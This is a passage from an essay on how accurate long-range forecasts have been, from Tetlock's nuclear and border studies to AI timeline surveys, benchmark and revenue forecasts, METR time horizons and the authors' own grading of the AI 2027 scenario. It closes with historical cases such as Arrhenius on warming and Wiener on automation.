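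In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last came due in 2022. They chose two slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance".

Both groups, of 13 and 34 people, estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one verifiable test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that uses the overall rate of change for that horizon as the probability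 for every country. Nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
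| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All the scores get worse as the horizon lengthens, but part of the increase is arithmetic, because rarer events give lower scores. The rule that gives every country the overall rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its score for nuclear weapons rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.10 at 25, as the rate rose from 2% to 12%.

A fairer test is how far the forecasters beat that rule. By 25 years, their advantage had mostly disappeared on borders but not on nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about two-thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half lower at 25. They had no advantage at five years, but only one event had happened by then. On borders, specialists and non-specialists alike had an error about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, and about an eighth lower at 25.

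The AUC results are similar. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan's tests came straight after India's, so there were arguably only two independent surprises. The statistical test that favoured the specialists treated 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

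Besides dismissing unlikely candidates, the specialists gave higher probabilities to the three countries that went nuclear. Over the 25-year horizon, they gave these countries an average of 71–75%, compared with 51–54% from the others. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away, and North Korea took nine. The specialists also gave Iran 52%, but they would have kept their advantage even if Iran were counted as a nuclear power.

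Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) that expertise helped because nuclear weapons are a technical subject, and newspaper readers tend to underestimate how hard the weapons are to build. Border disputes take less technical knowledge to understand, so specialists have less of an advantage. Tetlock and colleagues add that borders change for reasons too varied and local for any specialist to follow them everywhere. Both explanations are plausible, though they came after the results were known.

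Tetlock and colleagues also extended their error curves beyond 25 years. A century ahead, the nuclear specialists would still be more accurate than a forecaster who always says 50%, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage soon after fifty years. But always saying 50% is very easy to beat when the events are rare. For nuclear weapons at 25 years, predicting no change had an error of 0.12, less than half the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

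All the forecasts in Expert Political Judgment were due to resolve by 2026, except some questions about nuclear war that run until 2097. The 25-year results published in 2023 cover only borders and nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues have proposed a new tournament to run from 2024 to 2049.

### Does a good short-range record identify good long-range forecasters?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to test whether accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens by asking 169 specialists and superforecasters about both the next few years and threats to humanity up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions that came due first. Forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk.

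Good short-range forecasters may still prove more accurate at long range. But they disagreed with each other about the long run as much as everyone else did, so a reader can't tell which estimate to believe by looking only at theirs. Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields also had nearly identical short-range accuracy, which weakens the case for preferring either group on its record. The next questions resolve in 2030.

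Individual participants failed to beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. In Tetlock's older data, combining forecasts helped most at 25 years, and the combined forecast beat most individuals, though not always the best of them.

A forecasting record settles little when the event is rare, as the questions about nuclear war show. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so their records would not help anyone choose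 between them. Nobody has a record at that range. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts with horizons of more than a century.

Funders' own records are more encouraging, though they cover much shorter horizons. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found that forecasts by Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were no less accurate at longer horizons. But only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. The grantmakers also chose what to forecast, and may have looked further ahead only when the outcome seemed predictable.

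### From borders and bombs to technology

Whether these results apply to a technology depends on what is being forecast. For a quantity that drifts steadily, such as the cost of solar modules, errors grow fairly regularly with the horizon, so a twenty-year forecast can extend the trend and widen the error bars accordingly. A forecaster with a good short-range record deserves extra weight only if they have beaten the trend, which the tournament's individual participants did not. Plentiful data don't guarantee a steady drift, though. Poast points out that population is notoriously difficult to forecast several decades ahead, despite the wealth of data.

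If a type of event has happened often enough to estimate a base rate, a forecaster can start from that rate and adjust for the horizon. With a constant yearly risk *r*, the chance of at least one event in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. In Tetlock's sample, 23% of the borders changed in 25 years, which implies about 19% in twenty. Most people adjust too little. If the risk stays constant, an event with a 10% chance in five years has a 34% chance in twenty, but most forecasters who started at 10% or more ended up below the formula's figure. For technology, the greater danger is that the rate changes, as it did for famous mathematical problems in 2026.

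Specialists forecasting whether a country would build nuclear weapons had precedents, because other countries had already built them. They could ask whether the government had a weapons programme, felt threatened, and would be dissuaded by alliances or sanctions. Forecasters are in a similar position when they ask which countries or companies will copy a technology that already works. The nuclear result is some reason to trust specialists on such questions, even twenty years ahead.

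The specialists' success in forecasting nuclear proliferation over 25 years is little reason to trust them about an invention that nobody has made, because nobody knows which steps remain. A twenty-year forecast of a first invention should spread its probability over a wide range of dates, even if the forecaster has a good record on one-year questions. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range forecasts in one tournament to opinion polls, on the grounds that the conditions they depend on multiply with time. That seems about right for first inventions, but it is too sweeping for nuclear proliferation, where the specialists did well even though plenty could have changed.

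Forecasters can make some of their reasoning checkable before the outcome is known. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime's survival would count against the first person's reasoning well before any nuclear test. Someone forecasting an invention for 2046 can similarly state how likely its funding is to last until 2036, and how likely the invention is if the funding lasts.

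## How have forecasts of AI progress fared?

In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 people on when AI would reach adult human level, and he published the results in 1973. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives five figures from his graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper prints these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. If so, 37 of the 62 expected human-level AI by 2022 at the latest, and all 37 were too early.

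By 2006 people in the field had become much more cautious. At a conference at Dartmouth College for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen. Some of the change was probably due to the question, which set a higher standard for machines than Michie's had.

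AI researchers' forecasts about chess were at first too optimistic and later too pessimistic. In 1968 John McCarthy, Michie and others bet David Levy, a Scottish chess master, that a program would beat him within ten years, and they lost. In 1989 Levy polled participants in the World Computer Chess Championship on when a program would beat the world champion, and the usual mistake was to predict too late a date. The participants knew the programs well and could have extrapolated from their improvement, as Kurzweil did, but most evidently didn't.

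### How the median date has moved

Since 2012 researchers have polled AI specialists often enough to track their median forecast date for human-level AI. AI Impacts runs the longest series, surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the newest large panel, known as LEAP. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, with the general public for comparison.

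| Survey | People | Year with a 50% chance | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | Most professions, as well as a typical person |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Almost all economically relevant tasks |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Same as 2016 |
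| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Same as 2016 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Expert panel | 2050 | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than top-10% experts, at up to five times the human cost |

The 2019 figures come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), whose respondents also expected many smaller milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. The LEAP figures come from Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade current forecasts.

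The median forecast in AI Impacts' surveys moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 survey and the next one. Its predecessor GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so many researchers apparently changed their minds only after seeing a chatbot that anyone could use. Forecasts on the public prediction site Metaculus moved even further. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast there for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

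The dates have moved later as well as earlier, though. The 2012–13 respondents gave an earlier date than any later survey in the table. Their definition was easier to meet, and 115 of the 170 had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to run, including one for people working on AGI. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave 2050. LEAP's 2050 is also later than the 2047 from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. LEAP's panel includes people who aren't AI researchers, and it answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics.

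The medians also depend heavily on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some people when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, but the median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

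AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later combined the answers to both questions. It recommends reporting a range instead of a median year. The experts gave full automation a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so quoting only "2047" makes them look much more certain than they were.

### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but the surveys also asked about smaller achievements. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers from the 2016 survey.

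| Achievement | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Beat the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2025 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | About 2025 |
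| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

The largest error concerns mathematics. The last row comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents under the words "sooner than we thought". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) quotes the survey's median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. An OpenAI system solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years earlier than the median forecast, and Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

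LEAP's experts were closer, but they disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when LEAP asked them in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%.

A list like this one exaggerates how often experts predict achievements too late, because an achievement expected in 2050 can already have come early but can't yet be late. Only forecasts that were due by now could have erred in either direction, and one of these, the laundry forecast, failed. It was also the only forecast in the table that needed a robot, so its failure fits the pattern in older collections, where forecasters did worse on physical technology than on information technology.

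### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the best AI scores by June 2025 on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

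| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030. On this question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

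The three test scores are better evidence of a systematic error than the Olympiad result, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. If forecasters are well calibrated, the real score should land in the top tenth of their probability distribution about one time in ten. For the superforecasters, two of the three scores landed there, and the third was in roughly the top fifth. These results aren't independent, though, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all three scores and helped with the Olympiad too.

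The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's early questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores, which is a reason to trust them less on how capable AI will be in 2100. But the extinction risk also depends on how people and AI systems behave, and mathematics tests don't measure that.

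### One year ahead, with opposite results

Shorter forecasts have done better in some cases. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people did. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

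| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

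The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench. The median forecasts for the four tests scored in percentages missed by an average of 10 points. Assuming no further progress would have missed by an average of 30, even starting from o3's higher scores.

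Some forecasters who explained their Cybench answers ignored the trend and reasoned that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Their SWE-bench forecasts were 7 points too high, partly because they expected companies to work hard at a test the companies liked to advertise.

Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

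His own forecast was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% a year earlier. His forecasts for both tests were higher than most of the panel's.

AI Digest's readers did much better than Todd on FrontierMath, and his longer horizon can't explain the difference. They were forecasting about a year ahead and he about sixteen months. His 32% for December 2026 was also lower than the 40% they had forecast for December 2025, even though he made his forecast months later and had more recent evidence.

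Differences in who answered probably explain some of it. AI Digest's readers expected fast progress, but within that survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others and were not significantly more accurate. The choice of question also matters a good deal. The same people, looking the same distance ahead, were 7 points too high on SWE-bench and 20 too low on another test, so a review covering only SWE-bench would have made them look over-optimistic.

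The way people read percentages contributed too. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to use odds, the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. On FrontierMath the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69 during 2025, or about 34-fold, and then to about 16 by September 2026, or another 23-fold. The rise from 41% to 94% looks like a sudden leap, but in these terms it was only a little faster than the year before. (If o3's 24% counts as the starting score for 2025, the odds only doubled that year and 2026 does look like a leap.)

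Todd's forecasts were too low mainly because AI progress sped up. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as it did before. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, but the faster trend continued, so those figures were too low.

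Most of the forecasts that Todd scored therefore depended on whether the faster trend would last, and his ranking mainly shows which groups expected it to. If the trend had stopped in the middle of 2025, the superforecasters would probably have ranked best and the company leaders worst. The leaders may have known more, since they see unreleased models, but they also benefit from optimism, and eighteen months is too short to tell whether knowledge or incentives explain their forecasts. Superforecasters built their reputations in geopolitics, where forecasts are usually more accurate if they assume less change than the headlines suggest, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

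Year-ahead predictions about the AI industry as a whole have had a mixed record. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Lee reports that of the ten graded in October 2026, two had come true, five had partly come true and three were wrong. A prediction with several conditions counts as fully right only if every condition holds, a stricter standard than many graders of older collections used. The new edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee points out that this prediction will be hard to grade, unlike LEAP's forecast, which has a definition.

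### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Tests such as FrontierMath stop being useful for forecasting once models solve nearly everything in them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, devised a measure with no upper limit, based on how long a task takes a person:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
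3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the system's "50% time horizon".

(This is a different sense of "horizon" from the one used for forecasts.) The curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and *h* is one hour, the system succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore fifteen minutes. These were roughly the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published the measure in March 2025. METR found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that it might have been growing faster since 2024.

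Estimates of the present doubling time are much shorter. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. By then METR had released a new version of the measure that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up the pace. The difference matters more over longer periods. In three years, the time horizon grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and 512-fold if it doubles every four.

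According to Todd, most LEAP forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Three hours is twelve times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fifteen minutes, or about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, models would have reached three hours in about March 2027, so the forecasters had allowed for some acceleration, but not enough. The horizon actually doubled about every four months. Todd forecast six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October.

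The accuracy of extrapolation here depended on which period of data the forecaster extended. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a forecast that was nearly a year too late over two years. The trend since 2024 gave a close forecast, but in March 2025 it would have been based on only a few models.

It is even harder to use the trend to predict when a larger event will happen. The AI Futures Project uses it to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon this requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether to expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last.

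Kokotajlo originally thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In early 2026 he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

The group now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. It estimates how quickly the gain, uplift minus one, is doubling. If uplift is 1.5, the gain is 0.5, so uplift reaches 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict, but measuring it among a company's engineers is much harder than recording whether a model finished a task.

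### Two scenarios, graded by their authors

Kokotajlo has a longer record than most people who forecast AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the period up to 2026. He wrote his best guess for the first year, treated it as fact to guess what would happen in the next, and repeated this for each later year. He and Clara Collier went through how his predictions had turned out in an interview for Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

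| In the 2021 essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs that cost over $100 million | Correct |
| The US and China fight over chip exports in 2024 | This began in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories were late |
| By 2025, companies improve AI by letting it work longer before it answers, and care less about size | Correct |
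| AI learns to act independently by playing games such as *Diplomacy* | Companies used mathematics, programming and web-research problems |
| AI propaganda drives political groups onto separate internets by 2026 | This did not happen |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026 | Over a billion do |

Kokotajlo says he asked what the obvious next step would be once a given system existed. Models that predict text could become chatbots, chatbots could write notes to themselves to reach better answers, and several of them could then check one another's work. He thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the years right. His worst miss was assuming that technology companies would go on using their platforms to favour the left and that the right would build its own. Several of the companies instead changed sides or became more neutral. This fits Muehlhauser's impression that futurists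 foresee technology better than its social effects.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 is impressive, but a friendly conversation isn't a rigorous way to grade it. He admits that his predictions about chip factories weren't numerical enough to judge properly. The essay is also famous largely because so much of it came true, and nobody has collected the other stories about 2026 that people wrote in 2021 to compare it with.

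Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many numerical predictions, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had changed with the pace in the scenario, with a score of 1 meaning exactly on pace. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% as more data came in.

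Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The time horizon for coding tasks grew 1.04 times as fast as in the group's central forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the group had published that contained an error.

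The overall score also depends on the averaging method. The February figure of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the 65% figure and, to their credit, led with it even though it is less flattering to them. They also found most of the scenario's descriptive predictions on pace, such as unreliable personal assistants that few people used and coding agents that programmers adopted quickly.

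All these predictions concern the easier part of the scenario. The dramatic events in *AI 2027* take place during 2027, beginning when AI takes over AI research. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

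Their dates have since moved several times. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and in April he brought it forward to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than automated coding, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

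METR's new estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic had prompted the change. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By the group's calculation, AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. The November forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain number, and its dates, which have already moved this much within a year, could easily move again.

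### Revenue, adoption and the wider economy

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue even more consistently than AI systems' test scores. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but many also assumed that revenue would only double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that such growth would have produced at most $19 billion even from a starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

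Revenue forecasts again tended to be too low in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

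Sceptics who expected the industry to fail have done badly so far. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely read critic. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Meta, Google and Microsoft had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

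Predictions about workplaces and public life have more often been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

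These five forecasts were chosen because they attracted attention, so they can't show how accurate AI forecasts are on average. But three of the four that failed were about work, which requires an AI to do more than pass a test. Amodei's forecast was also much closer to being right than Hinton's, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

AI Digest's forecasters also overestimated public concern about AI. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. A few forecast more than 5%, partly because they expected AI to cause visible job losses.

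People can expect slow adoption without doubting that AI works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will matter a great deal, but that its effects will arrive only as fast as organisations can change their procedures, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. Their view is more moderate than that of the sceptics described in Understanding AI, who consider AI practically useless. The Picturephone and Baer's observation that telecommunications technologies took twenty years or more to go from launch to saturation both support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

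On this view, test scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. RE-Bench contains self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas a real AI laboratory has millions of lines of code and many projects running at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says, and Epoch AI largely agrees, that models have become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

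The record so far is compatible with the view that AI will affect the economy slowly, but it is a weak test of that view. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Kokotajlo was also right when he wrote in 2021 that AI would not yet have raised economic growth in 2026. But it is easy to correctly forecast no large change over a year or two. LEAP's median expert expects AI to matter about as much by 2040 as the "technology of the century", so most of the predicted effects aren't due for years. The available adoption figures are slight evidence against the slow view. Most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

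Rapid revenue growth doesn't refute the slow view either, because AI revenue is still small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026, which is about a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. If that revenue tripled in each of the next two years, it would be about 3% of GDP, and AI's effects would be hard to miss in national statistics. People who expect slow adoption should therefore expect revenue growth to fall well below that rate by 2028, while those who expect an economic transformation within a few years should expect it to continue.

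## Can a forecast made decades ahead guide action?

Someone who correctly forecasts that human-level AI will arrive this century may still not know what to do about it now. Muehlhauser took this objection to MIRI's work seriously, and in 2013 he paid the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop a stronger version of it and look for historical cases that would test it.

In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick (2013) quotes Muehlhauser's worry that a targeted action taken decades early may have no lasting effect, fail to achieve its aim or backfire. If that usually happens, MIRI's research on designing safe AI was a poor bet, and broad improvements such as better decision-making institutions would be a better one because they help with whatever crisis comes.

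The two men listed cases in which people had acted on forecasts of ten or more years ahead. A commenter objected that many of these cases are famous because the forecaster was right or had a large effect, so the ratio of successes to failures on the list means almost nothing. Sinick replied that he wasn't simply counting successes. The cases are more useful for showing where a plan can fail even when part of the forecast is sound.

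### Right about the physics, wrong about what to do

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated, with pencil and paper, how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. In his equation each doubling of the gas adds the same number of degrees, and MIRI notes in its summary of Sinick's findings that scientists still use this equation. Arrhenius estimated that one doubling would add 11 to 14.5°F (about 6 to 8°C). Distillations' *Future Calculations* puts the estimate from current models at 5.5 to 9°F. His estimate was too high, but by less than a factor of three.

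Arrhenius's physics was much better than his predictions about the timing and effects of warming. According to History of Information's *Svante Arrhenius is the First to Predict the Possibility of Man-Made Global*, he expected significant warming to take about 3,000 years, partly because he didn't foresee how quickly people would burn fossil fuels. He also welcomed it, telling readers in 1908 to hope for "more equable and better climates" and bigger harvests. Hardly anyone acted on this, though the quality of his physics would have given people a reason to trust him. If they had burned coal faster for the good of humanity, today's scientific consensus implies that they would have done harm.

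A forecaster therefore has to know which outcome is better as well as what will happen. Suppose an action does an amount of good *V* if the person has judged this correctly and an equal amount of harm if not. If the chance of judging correctly is *q*, the expected value is

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*V* = (2*q* − 1)*V*.

When *q* is 90%, this is 0.8*V*. At 60% it is 0.2*V*, and below 50% it would be better to do nothing. Forecasting the date more accurately does not raise *q*. MIRI and Dario Amodei both think superhuman AI may be only a few years away, but MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building it and Amodei's company is trying to build it.

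The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, expected automation to cause a depression that would make the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He acted on this forecast soon after the Second World War by trying to warn union leaders, but he did not persuade them. Sinick's *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013) suggests that the prediction was naive. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, but unemployment rose from about 6% in Wiener's day to about 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Depression.

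Sinick thinks Wiener trusted one argument that looked strong and overlooked how economies adjust. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, some workers move to buns and the same 30 units make fifteen of each.

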